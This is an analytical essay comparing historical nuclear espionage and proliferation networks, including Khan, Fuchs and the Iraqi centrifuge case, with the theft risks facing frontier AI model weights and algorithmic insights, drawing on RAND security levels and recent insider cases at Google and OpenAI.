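# What Illicit Nuclear Proliferation Networks Reveal About the Security of Frontier Model Weights

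## What was stolen in the nuclear cases and what could be stolen from an AI company

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that do not have them. Much of it has happened through theft and covert trade. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, copied designs for enriching uranium. He later sold the technology to other states through a network of suppliers and brokers.

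Artificial intelligence (AI) companies now hold secrets that governments and criminals may want as much as nuclear secrets. A frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, is stored as a computer file. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computers can run the model without its developer's restrictions. How much the nuclear cases help in guarding such files depends on what the thieves took, which was mostly knowledge of how to make something.

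### What a bomb requires

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a working design, and people skilled enough to produce the material and build the weapon. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains little of the useful isotope, uranium-235, and an industrial process called enrichment raises its share. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel. In *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and Horizontal Proliferation in the Asia-Pacific Region*, Carlson (2021), who ran Australia's nuclear safeguards office for two decades, puts producing this material first among the elements of a weapons capability, ahead of making and deploying the weapon. Grape, Branger and colleagues (2025), in *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons*, compared the programmes of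 ten states and also call fissile material the hardest part.

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to producing fissile material rather than designing the bombs. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the United States spent about $1.9 billion on the project through the end of 1945. Oak Ridge in Tennessee took 63 per cent of the money, and its three enrichment plants alone cost a little over half of the project's total. The plutonium works at Hanford took another 21 per cent, and Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, took 4 per cent.

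In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) concludes from these figures that the bomb was more a feat of industrial production than of research. He applies the point to wartime Germany, whose scientists were not too far from understanding the problem but whose programme never came near the industrial stage. The physics was also the easiest part for the American government to publish afterwards. Official accounts left out the difficult parts, which were the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering know-how. Some of that know-how is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot learn from documents.

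The most valuable thing to steal was a cheaper way to make fissile material. From the 1960s that meant the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates the lighter uranium isotope from the heavier one. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but dropped them because they kept breaking down, and relied instead on enormous, expensive plants that used other methods. German and Austrian prisoners later helped the Soviet Union solve the reliability problem, and one of them, Gernot Zippe, repeated the work at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960.

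The National Security Archive (2012) published a declassified study that the contractor Union Carbide wrote for the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1960. The study concluded that a small, hidden centrifuge plant, enough for a few weapons, would not be very hard to build. It estimated that a highly industrial country such as West Germany or Sweden would need about five years to produce bomb-grade uranium, and that a country with little industry would need about eight years, provided it had foreign help. In 1964 the company revised its figures. An industrial country starting from scratch would need eight years, but only five if it had some knowledge of what the Americans had done. The three-year difference is a rough official estimate of the time a leak could save, made a decade before anyone could check it against a real case.

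Governments were slow to classify centrifuge technology. In 1960 the West German and Dutch centrifuge programmes, then among the most advanced in the world, were unclassified commercial projects, and the United States pressed both governments during the 1960s to classify them. British officials warned their American counterparts about centrifuges during the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which all but five states give up nuclear weapons and accept inspection in return for access to peaceful nuclear energy. According to Carlson, nobody changed the draft to address the problem.

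Centrifuges were an awkward problem because they are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civil and weapons uses. FAS's *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* notes that the same machines can produce reactor fuel or weapons uranium. Centrifuges also suit concealment. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) explains that a centrifuge plant draws little electricity, releases little that a distant sensor could detect, and can sit in a building that looks like any other factory.

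Grape and colleagues find that Pakistan, North Korea and Iran all shifted from plutonium towards uranium after they obtained centrifuge technology through Khan, and that Iraq got its centrifuge designs from a small group of Germans. Across the ten nuclear programmes they studied, foreign partners and illicit networks influenced a state's choice of material more than its uranium deposits or its choice of missile or aircraft did.

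### What an AI company has to lose

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers. During training, computers process huge quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve the model's outputs. The finished numbers are called the model weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that does much of its work on national security, chose the weights as the thing most worth protecting because they combine every expensive input, including the computing power, the data and the researchers' improvements to the method.

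RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also cited an estimate that running a trained model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). At that rate, the money that trained GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These are old prices for old models, but the reason for the gap has not changed. Training has to work through the whole body of data to find the right values for the model's weights, whereas running the model only requires calculating with those values. Copying the weights, a file of a few terabytes, costs almost nothing.

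A thief who gets the weights therefore avoids nearly all of the cost. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them.

Model weights resemble enriched uranium in that both are the product of the costly step, but weights can be stolen without anything going missing. Uranium is a physical stock, so the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, can look for missing material. If someone copies a company's weights, the company still has them, and the thief can make a second copy as easily as the first and pass it to someone else.

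The other thing to steal is an algorithmic insight. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. The definition covers work at every stage, including new architectures, better ways to clean training data, methods that improve a model after its main training, and techniques that make a finished model run faster. It excludes model weights, raw datasets and anything already public, although someone who holds a model's weights can work out some of the techniques used to build it.

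Insights matter because they let a developer get more out of every other input. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods alone halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

They are also much harder to lock up. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers. An insight may exist at once in source code, in an internal document, in a chat message and in the heads of the people who thought of it. Some insights run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which gives them a measure of natural protection, but others fit into a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer,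 the architecture behind modern language models: the core idea was compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. (Its inventors published it.)

The two kinds of theft also benefit the thief differently. A stolen weight file provides a working capability at once, but only that of one model, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief later trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more useful. A rival who had obtained the method before publication would not have gained a working model, but would have had an advantage in training each later generation of models. The rival would still have needed computers, data and capable engineers.

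That last condition makes algorithmic insights close to what Khan took. Before a centrifuge drawing can be used to enrich uranium, somebody has to make the parts, assemble the machines and learn to keep them running. The nearest AI counterpart of the most famous nuclear theft is therefore the theft of an algorithmic insight, although public concern tends to focus on the weights. A stolen weight file would be something like a stock of bomb-grade uranium that anyone could copy, and nuclear history has no good equivalent.

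### How RAND grades attackers and defences

Whether model weights are secure depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's 2024 study therefore uses two matching scales. The first sorts attacks into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the people, time and money behind them. The second defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should hold against attacks in the class of the same number.

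| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but real access |
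| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades |

The leading cyber powers can mount an OC4 operation more than a hundred times a year, so a company at SL4 can expect to withstand a state's routine attacks. These states reserve OC5 operations for the handful of targets they want most. RAND therefore makes a weaker claim for SL5. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers or most of them, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024, RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5.

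The requirements rise steeply from SL2 to SL5. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off laptops. At SL3, far fewer people can access them, and only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it. SL5 cuts the stored weights off from outside networks, except for copies in production use, and requires eight independent layers of protection, compared with two at SL3.

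RAND built these levels from published cases and interviews with 32 experts in government, the security industry and AI companies. It first listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at the weights, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. The levels themselves are less well supported, especially near the top. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the strongest attackers ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would stop anybody to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that claims to meet SL4 is therefore claiming to have taken the steps that a divided group of experts thought sufficient.

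At SL3, RAND groups insiders with outside criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. An insider who works for a foreign government does not fit neatly in that class, and several of the nuclear thieves were such insiders.

The 2026 study carries the scheme over to insights, with five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) against the same five classes of attacker. It rests on a literature review and on the judgements of 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 while ten contributed in their own time. The study lists 44 attack vectors in nine broad categories:

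- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or exposed credentials
- undermining the access controls
- getting around those controls altogether
- attacks peculiar to AI systems
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or placing a job candidate
- surveillance and other unusual access to data or networks
- physical entry
- attacks through suppliers

Most of the vectors come from the earlier list. Six are specific to insights, and most of those involve people talking or being watched, such as a former employee sharing what they remember, a conversation that draws out a secret, or someone reading a colleague's screen over their shoulder. The experts rated human intelligence as the most serious category. They also thought even the weakest class of attacker could use several of the vectors, including former employees. The panel had only twenty people, but the 2024 interviewees had also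 agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

Each insight level adds to the protection the weights already have. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good office security, with sensitive research shared only with the teams that need it. ISL3 adds formal document classification and an insider-threat programme. By ISL4 a company would shield rooms against eavesdropping and restrict its employees' foreign travel, and ISL5 calls for government-style clearances, a ban on remote work and possibly living quarters on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which level a company should choose. A company that thinks its weights are the likelier target might reasonably hold them at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

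### Four routes, and when a route carries over

RAND's lists describe the theft itself. In the nuclear cases, much also happened before and after the theft, and four routes cover most of it. An insider is a person whose authorised access lets them take or reveal what they are trusted with. Espionage here means collection that a government directs, through recruited agents, technical intrusion or its own officials. An intermediary is a person or firm that passes goods, designs or access from a source to a user who could not get them directly. Dual-use procurement is the purchase of ordinary goods for a purpose the buyer hides.

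The routes usually overlap, as Khan's case shows. Khan copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. In August 1975, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company for components. Pakistan then equipped a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta with dual-use technology from several suppliers. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology abroad, moving parts from a factory in Malaysia through a hub in Dubai.

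Khan was the insider. He worked at the contractor from 1972 to 1975, according to *Part 1* (2021), an online history of the affair. The embassy physicist, who appears in a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), brought in the state. The Kahuta purchases were dual-use procurement, and intermediaries were responsible for the factory and the hub described in RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*. The espionage label fits least well. Wood and colleagues write that India's 1974 nuclear test moved Khan to help Pakistan, which makes him more a volunteer than a recruit, but other accounts date the theft to 1973, before the test.

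A nuclear route carries over to AI if its access, motive and means of transfer all have counterparts there, and fails if any one of them is missing. Access means that somebody in an AI company, or somebody able to get in, can reach the secret as Khan could reach the drawings. Motive means that this person and whoever receives the secret both have a reason to act that outweighs the risk. Motives can change, as Khan's did when he went from serving his country to selling for profit. The means of transfer is whatever moves the stolen thing to a place where someone can use it.

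Carlson similarly explains a state's decision to seek nuclear weapons by its capability, its motivation and the barriers in its way. The test excludes barriers because a defender can change them, and it makes sense to ask whether a route exists before asking how to block it.

The same route can also carry over from the nuclear cases for insights but not for weights. An engineer can leave the building with an architecture in mind, as RAND pointed out in 2024, but nobody can memorise several terabytes of weights, so for weights the route of relying on an insider's memory fails at the third condition.

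The counterparts don't have to look alike either. Khan's network needed a ship to move its centrifuge parts, and in October 2003 a consignment was unloaded from one, the BBC China, at the Italian port of Taranto. A thief can move a weight file over a network connection, which leaves no cargo to unload. A smuggling route can therefore have a counterpart in AI even if removing the cargo, the measure that once blocked it, has none.

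## Insiders who took secrets out

Some insiders work for a foreign intelligence service. A handler tells them what to look for and arranges to collect it, as Soviet officers did with Klaus Fuchs, the German-born physicist who passed on Manhattan Project secrets. Other insiders act on their own initiative. They decide what to take, and may not have a buyer or a cause when they start.

A spy's dealings with a foreign service leave traces outside the workplace that counter-intelligence officers can look for. An insider acting alone has no such dealings at first and may have taken the job in good faith, in which case even a thorough check before hiring would find nothing. Any signs will appear later and at work, for instance in questions that have little to do with the person's own project.

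### Khan at FDO, 1972 to 1975

Khan was an unremarkable hire. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that he came to Europe to study in 1961 and by 1972 had an engineering degree from Delft and a doctorate from Leuven. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch subcontracting laboratory for Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco. He worked on the metal components of centrifuges.

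What Khan was cleared to see is harder to establish. *Part 1* summarises a British government file that contains two versions. In one, Khan was cleared only for "restricted" material, but his employers gave him secret Urenco documents because of a misunderstanding. In the other, he held a secret clearance, but a security officer failed to tell the Joint Commission, the three-country body that had to approve any outsider who worked on the project. The officer had to retire over it. In both versions, Khan read material that the three governments had never jointly agreed to show him.

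He also went to places he had no clearance to enter. Within a week of starting he visited UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo, and Laufer writes that he went back many times with his employers' consent. In late 1974, UCN asked him to translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges into Dutch, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to them. According to the British file, he spent several days in a part of the site called the "brain box", and somebody saw him in the production area with a writing pad. FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped with the translation.

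Accounts differ on when Khan first raised concern. Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began watching him soon after he joined, because he kept asking for technical information unrelated to his projects. British officials recorded that he had worked without incident until 1975, and they saw no grounds for thinking he had collected information for Pakistan before then. These accounts could both be true if Dutch intelligence had noticed his questions but did not yet know why he was asking them. But if Laufer is right about the date, UCN gave the German designs to a man its own country's intelligence service was already watching.

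Khan's colleagues had better evidence than the authorities did. He asked staff to photograph centrifuge drawings for him, and some of them received offers of trips to Pakistan. Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO and friend of Khan's, later said that he had warned his managers and that they had told him to keep quiet.

In October 1975, FDO moved Khan off enrichment work but kept him employed. Dutch officials were increasingly concerned about him, and witnesses had reportedly heard him asking suspicious questions at a nuclear trade show in Switzerland. On 15 December he left abruptly for Pakistan, taking copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly a hundred companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

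Even then the response was mild. Khan wrote from Pakistan to Urenco staff and contractors, sometimes through intermediaries, asking for more information. He kept visiting the Netherlands and toured the factory of a firm that made steel tubes for Pakistan. According to the British file, it became known only in 1979 how serious his actions were. American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, because they wanted to keep monitoring him. As Laufer tells it, Western services then missed his shift from buying centrifuge parts to selling them, so the monitoring did not produce the intelligence that might have justified leaving him free.

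The British file shows another failure, unrelated to Khan personally. Security vetting tested whether a person could be trusted with classified papers, but officials assumed that a clearance also settled the non-proliferation question of whether know-how might reach a state that wanted a bomb. In the mid-1970s, they may not even have thought of Pakistan as such a state.

### Spy, opportunist or patriot

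Khan volunteered to help Pakistan before he received his best access. India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. The translation job that gave him that access came late in the year.

That sequence counts against the idea that he was a spy from the beginning, and *Part 1* finds no sign in the British file that he took the job in 1972 in order to steal. The case for calling him a spy rests on what he did later. From September 1974 he was collecting secrets that he had offered to a government, and by August 1975 that government's embassy in Belgium was trying to buy centrifuge components. A Dutch court convicted him of espionage in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the conviction two years later.

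There is also a good case that Khan acted opportunistically. *Part 1* is by a specialist who had previously written that Khan stole the technology from Urenco. After reading the file, the specialist concluded that theft was only part of the explanation, because the Dutch had shown Khan secrets he should never have seen. This seems right about how he got access, but it is less convincing as an explanation of what he did with it. A translator has no need to ask colleagues for photographs of drawings, or to take away blueprints and a list of suppliers.

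Khan's 1974 letter to Bhutto is the best evidence that he acted out of patriotism, since he offered to serve without naming a price. He reportedly received more than $100 million from later sales to Libya alone, but his motives in the late 1990s are poor evidence of his motives in 1974.

Khan is probably still best described as a volunteer, unless the accounts that date the theft to 1973 are right. If his motive formed in 1974, no check in May 1972 could have found it. A second check after the Indian test might have, and *Part 1* counts the lack of continuing review among the main Dutch failures.

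### The Germans who sold to Iraq

Iraq obtained its centrifuge designs from German specialists who had no patriotic motive. Karl-Heinz Schaab had worked on centrifuges at MAN Technologie, a contractor to the German side of Urenco. Around 1990 he sold Iraq classified centrifuge documents. Bruno Stemmler and Walter Busse, who had also worked at MAN, advised Iraq on its centrifuge programme. A German court convicted Schaab of treason in 1999.

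Khan and Schaab did not share a cause, but both got their knowledge at a contractor. This may not be a coincidence, because a subcontractor needs the secret to do its work but the rules for protecting it are made elsewhere. The Joint Commission, an international committee, could rule on Khan only if it was told that a Dutch laboratory employed a foreigner, and one officer's failure to report this was enough to prevent a ruling. Still, two firms are weak evidence for a general rule. The other failings at FDO, lax handling of documents on site and warnings that had no effect, are well documented only in Khan's case.

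Schaab represents another type of insider, the specialist who sells what he learned on an earlier project. By 1990, anyone who had spent years working on centrifuges in Europe had knowledge that a few governments would pay for, and kept it even after losing access to the workplace.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

The AI case with the fullest court record resembles Khan's in several ways. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account, according to trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions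 Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

While still working at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and later founded another, which he led as chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. The authorities arrested him in March 2024.

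The documents Ding took described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. Some were blueprints for chips that Google had designed to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. None of the documents contained a trained model. Khan similarly took plans for an enrichment plant but not the uranium. A buyer of Ding's documents would still have needed to make or buy the chips, assemble the machines and get the software running on them.

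In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of that proof and upheld the trade-secret counts. In his ruling he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison, according to Reuters, and the court scheduled Ding's sentencing for 1 September.

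Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and in October the State Department sanctioned his company and investors linked to it.

The prosecution had some evidence of a link to the state. Ding had stressed China's national AI policies in his presentations to investors. In late 2023 he had also applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government, writing that he planned to help China reach an internationally competitive level of computing power. The jury found this evidence sufficient, but the judge did not. An entrepreneur in a country whose government subsidises AI has good commercial reasons to talk this way, so such remarks do little to show whether he wants to help the state or promote his business. Prosecutors had no evidence against Ding comparable to Khan's letter to Bhutto.

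The distinction made little practical difference to Google, because the same pages had left the company and any recipient could have used them equally well, whatever Ding's motive.

### The recorder at OpenAI

The second AI case is unresolved. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used at one of the company's San Francisco buildings. It was plugged into the television's USB port. The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. The company fired him.

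The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises a criminal complaint alleging that Alfozan planted the device in a room he had no authority to enter, where meetings often covered proprietary research, product plans and dealings with government. According to further allegations in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room half a dozen times in September. The room itself had no camera, so OpenAI installed one after the discovery, and prosecutors say it filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. They also say he left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder in another room.

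Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Judge Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's trial, has set the trial for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

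Nobody has established in court what the recordings were for, and prosecutors have not said what Alfozan might have wanted to do with them. They have pointed instead to his contacts in Saudi Arabia. According to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), prosecutors say he was in frequent touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture there. They say he replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. They also say he was days away from flying to Saudi Arabia, and that a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave the day after his arrest.

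Alfozan's lawyers say he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for a paternity leave of about two months. They add that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview due in November. This account weakens the flight as evidence of what the recorder was for, though it does not explain the recorder itself.

In October, magistrate judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held until trial. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay any bond the court set, an offer Tse compared to a blank cheque. On 24 November, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. Alfozan was to put up half the money and three old friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

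Tse's reason was the lack of evidence that Alfozan had spied for Saudi Arabia. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he told the hearing, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that this argument assumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing CNBC. On 25 November they asked for the release to be revoked, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December.

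If the allegations are true, the target was conversation in a meeting room, where a recorder could capture algorithmic insights but not a weight file. The case would also resemble Khan's visits to Almelo, in that a legitimate employee went somewhere his job did not take him. Khan's employer went along with the visits for years, whereas OpenAI found the device within about two days of its installation and the FBI made an arrest nine days later.

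### Applicants under false names

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a different sort of insider threat in the filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026. It told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs at the company and that it expected more such applicants. It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure employees after they joined. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the passage on false identities.

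Companies write such passages partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the forecast should carry somewhat less weight. The statement that it has already happened is harder to dismiss, because a company can get into legal trouble for telling investors something false. That statement does not show whether the applicants wanted secrets or simply a salary.

Someone who applies under a false name has planned the deception before starting work, and so is more like a planted agent than like Khan. Vetting has a reasonable chance of catching this kind of applicant because it can uncover the false identity, whereas Khan's name and qualifications were genuine.

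### Whether the insider route carries over

No insider is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. Ding took documents about infrastructure, OpenAI has reported no sign that Alfozan accessed its weights, and Anthropic described job applications. This offers little reassurance. Khan's theft became notorious because Pakistan used the results to build an enrichment plant, which is hard to hide forever. A thief who copied a weight file and ran the model privately might leave nothing comparable for outsiders to notice.

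Insiders can clearly take algorithmic insights and engineering know-how out in the same way. Ding's job gave him access to the documents, and he moved the files to a personal cloud account for the sake of his own company. No foreign intelligence service had to recruit him, and the judge read the evidence as showing that he was not very good at taking secrets. Schaab's example also applies, since AI researchers change employers and take what they have learned with them.

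Weights are harder for the same kind of insider to steal. Two thousand pages of text make a small file, whereas a company has some chance of noticing a transfer of terabytes of weights. Fewer employees need access to the weights than need to understand the methods, so only a small number of people could take them. An insider who got a copy out would still need a buyer with enough computing power to run it, but several governments and many companies have that much, so the motive is clear.

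The number of people who could take a secret depends on habits as much as on rules. Under the rules, hardly any foreign national could see Urenco's designs, and three governments decided who could. In practice, the documents needed translating, Khan read German, and he took them home in the evenings. An AI company would learn more about who could take its weights from the record of who opened the files in the past year than from the list of people with permission.

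## Espionage directed by states

Khan chose what to copy and found a government to give it to. In state-directed espionage, an intelligence service picks the target, arranges meetings, sends couriers and tells the source what to bring next. It can also assign several people to the same secret without telling them about one another. A source may still have volunteered, as two of the three best-known Soviet spies at Los Alamos did.

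### Three sources at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the following year, after Hitler came to power. In 1941 the physicist Rudolf Peierls hired him for Britain's atomic bomb project, and within months Fuchs had offered what he knew to Soviet intelligence. Britain made him a citizen in 1942. At the end of 1943 it sent him to the United States with a group of scientists joining the Manhattan Project.

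In New York, Klaus Fuchs worked on the theory of a uranium enrichment process, and in August 1944 he moved to the theoretical division at Los Alamos. He passed on material from both posts, first about enrichment and then about the plutonium bomb. After the war he continued from Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, until 1949.

Theodore Hall, one of the youngest physicists at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb. He had gone straight to Los Alamos after graduating from Harvard at 18. In October 1944, while on leave in New York, he and a college friend looked for a Soviet official who would take his offer of information seriously. Hall later explained that he had feared what an American monopoly on the bomb might lead to.

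David Greenglass was an army machinist in the Los Alamos workshops. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who already ran a group of engineers spying for the Soviet Union, recruited him in late 1944 with the help of Greenglass's wife, Ruth. Greenglass supplied rough sketches of parts made in the workshops and the names of people who worked at the laboratory.

### Why one source was not enough

Soviet leaders did not fully trust the intelligence they received. Lavrenty Beria, the security chief who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, suspected that the Americans might be feeding his agents false information, which could have sent an expensive programme in the wrong direction. One spy's reports could not settle whether the information was reliable. Fuchs, for example, might have been under American control, or might have misunderstood something outside his own field.

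Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other. When both described the same approach to the bomb, deception became much less likely, because the Americans would have had to fool or control two physicists in different parts of the laboratory. Greenglass's sketches were crude, but they came from the workshop and gave a third view of the same work. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, compared the reports with his own scientists' calculations and sent back questions for the spies to answer.

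Having several sources also kept information coming when Soviet intelligence lost contact with one of them. Fuchs was out of touch with his courier for more than six months around his move to Los Alamos, and Hall made his offer during that time. Several sources also helped Soviet intelligence get around compartmentalisation, the practice of giving each person only the part of a secret that their work needs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted on it. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design, though historians disagree about how many years the spying saved.

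### How long detection took

The first break came on 5 September 1945, when Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with more than a hundred secret documents. They exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the atomic project in Canada, but none of the three spies at Los Alamos. Canadian police found Fuchs's name in a suspect's address book, but nobody treated it as important. MI5, the British security service, looked into Fuchs more than once after the war and left him in his job.

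Codebreaking exposed Fuchs. In 1943 the US Army began work on coded Soviet telegrams, in a programme later called Venona. The Soviet cipher was unbreakable as long as its users never repeated a page of the random key, but in 1942 the makers of the key had printed some pages twice. In December 1946 an American codebreaker read a telegram from 1944 that listed scientists on the Manhattan Project. By September 1949, weeks after the Soviet test, the codebreakers and the FBI had traced another wartime report to Fuchs.

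Neither government wanted to reveal the decrypts in court, so MI5 needed a confession. Its interrogator, William Skardon, began questioning Fuchs in December 1949, and Fuchs confessed in January 1950.

The case then led investigators to Harry Gold, the courier who had met Fuchs in America. Gold had collected material from both Fuchs and Greenglass on a single trip to New Mexico in June 1945. His Soviet controller had ordered him to meet both, against the usual practice of keeping sources apart. As a result, the FBI was able to trace Greenglass through Gold five years later.

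The decrypts also pointed to Hall, but he was never prosecuted. He admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and prosecutors had no evidence they were willing to show a jury. The public learned about him only after the US government began releasing the decrypts in 1995.

| Spy | Began spying | First questioned as a suspect | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | 1941 | December 1949 | About eight years | Sentenced to 14 years, served nine |
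| Hall | Late 1944 | March 1951 | Over six years | Never charged |
| Greenglass | Late 1944 | June 1950 | Over five years | Sentenced to 15 years, served nearly ten |

In 2019 historians identified a fourth Soviet source at Los Alamos, the army engineer Oscar Seborer, who had died in Moscow four years earlier.

Security officers at Los Alamos caught none of the four spies. The evidence against Fuchs and Hall came from Soviet telegrams, which the United States could read only because of a printing shortcut. Without that shortcut, Fuchs might have kept his post at Harwell for many more years.

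### How well AI companies are protected against states

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), another account of the same article, puts both companies below level 3.

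The difference is small beside the distance to level 4, the first meant to withstand a leading state's routine operations.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies' spending on security did not match their own statements about the risks and that the government should require more of them.

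Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair complaint about precision, because an outside reviewer can miss undisclosed defences, though they can also miss weaknesses.

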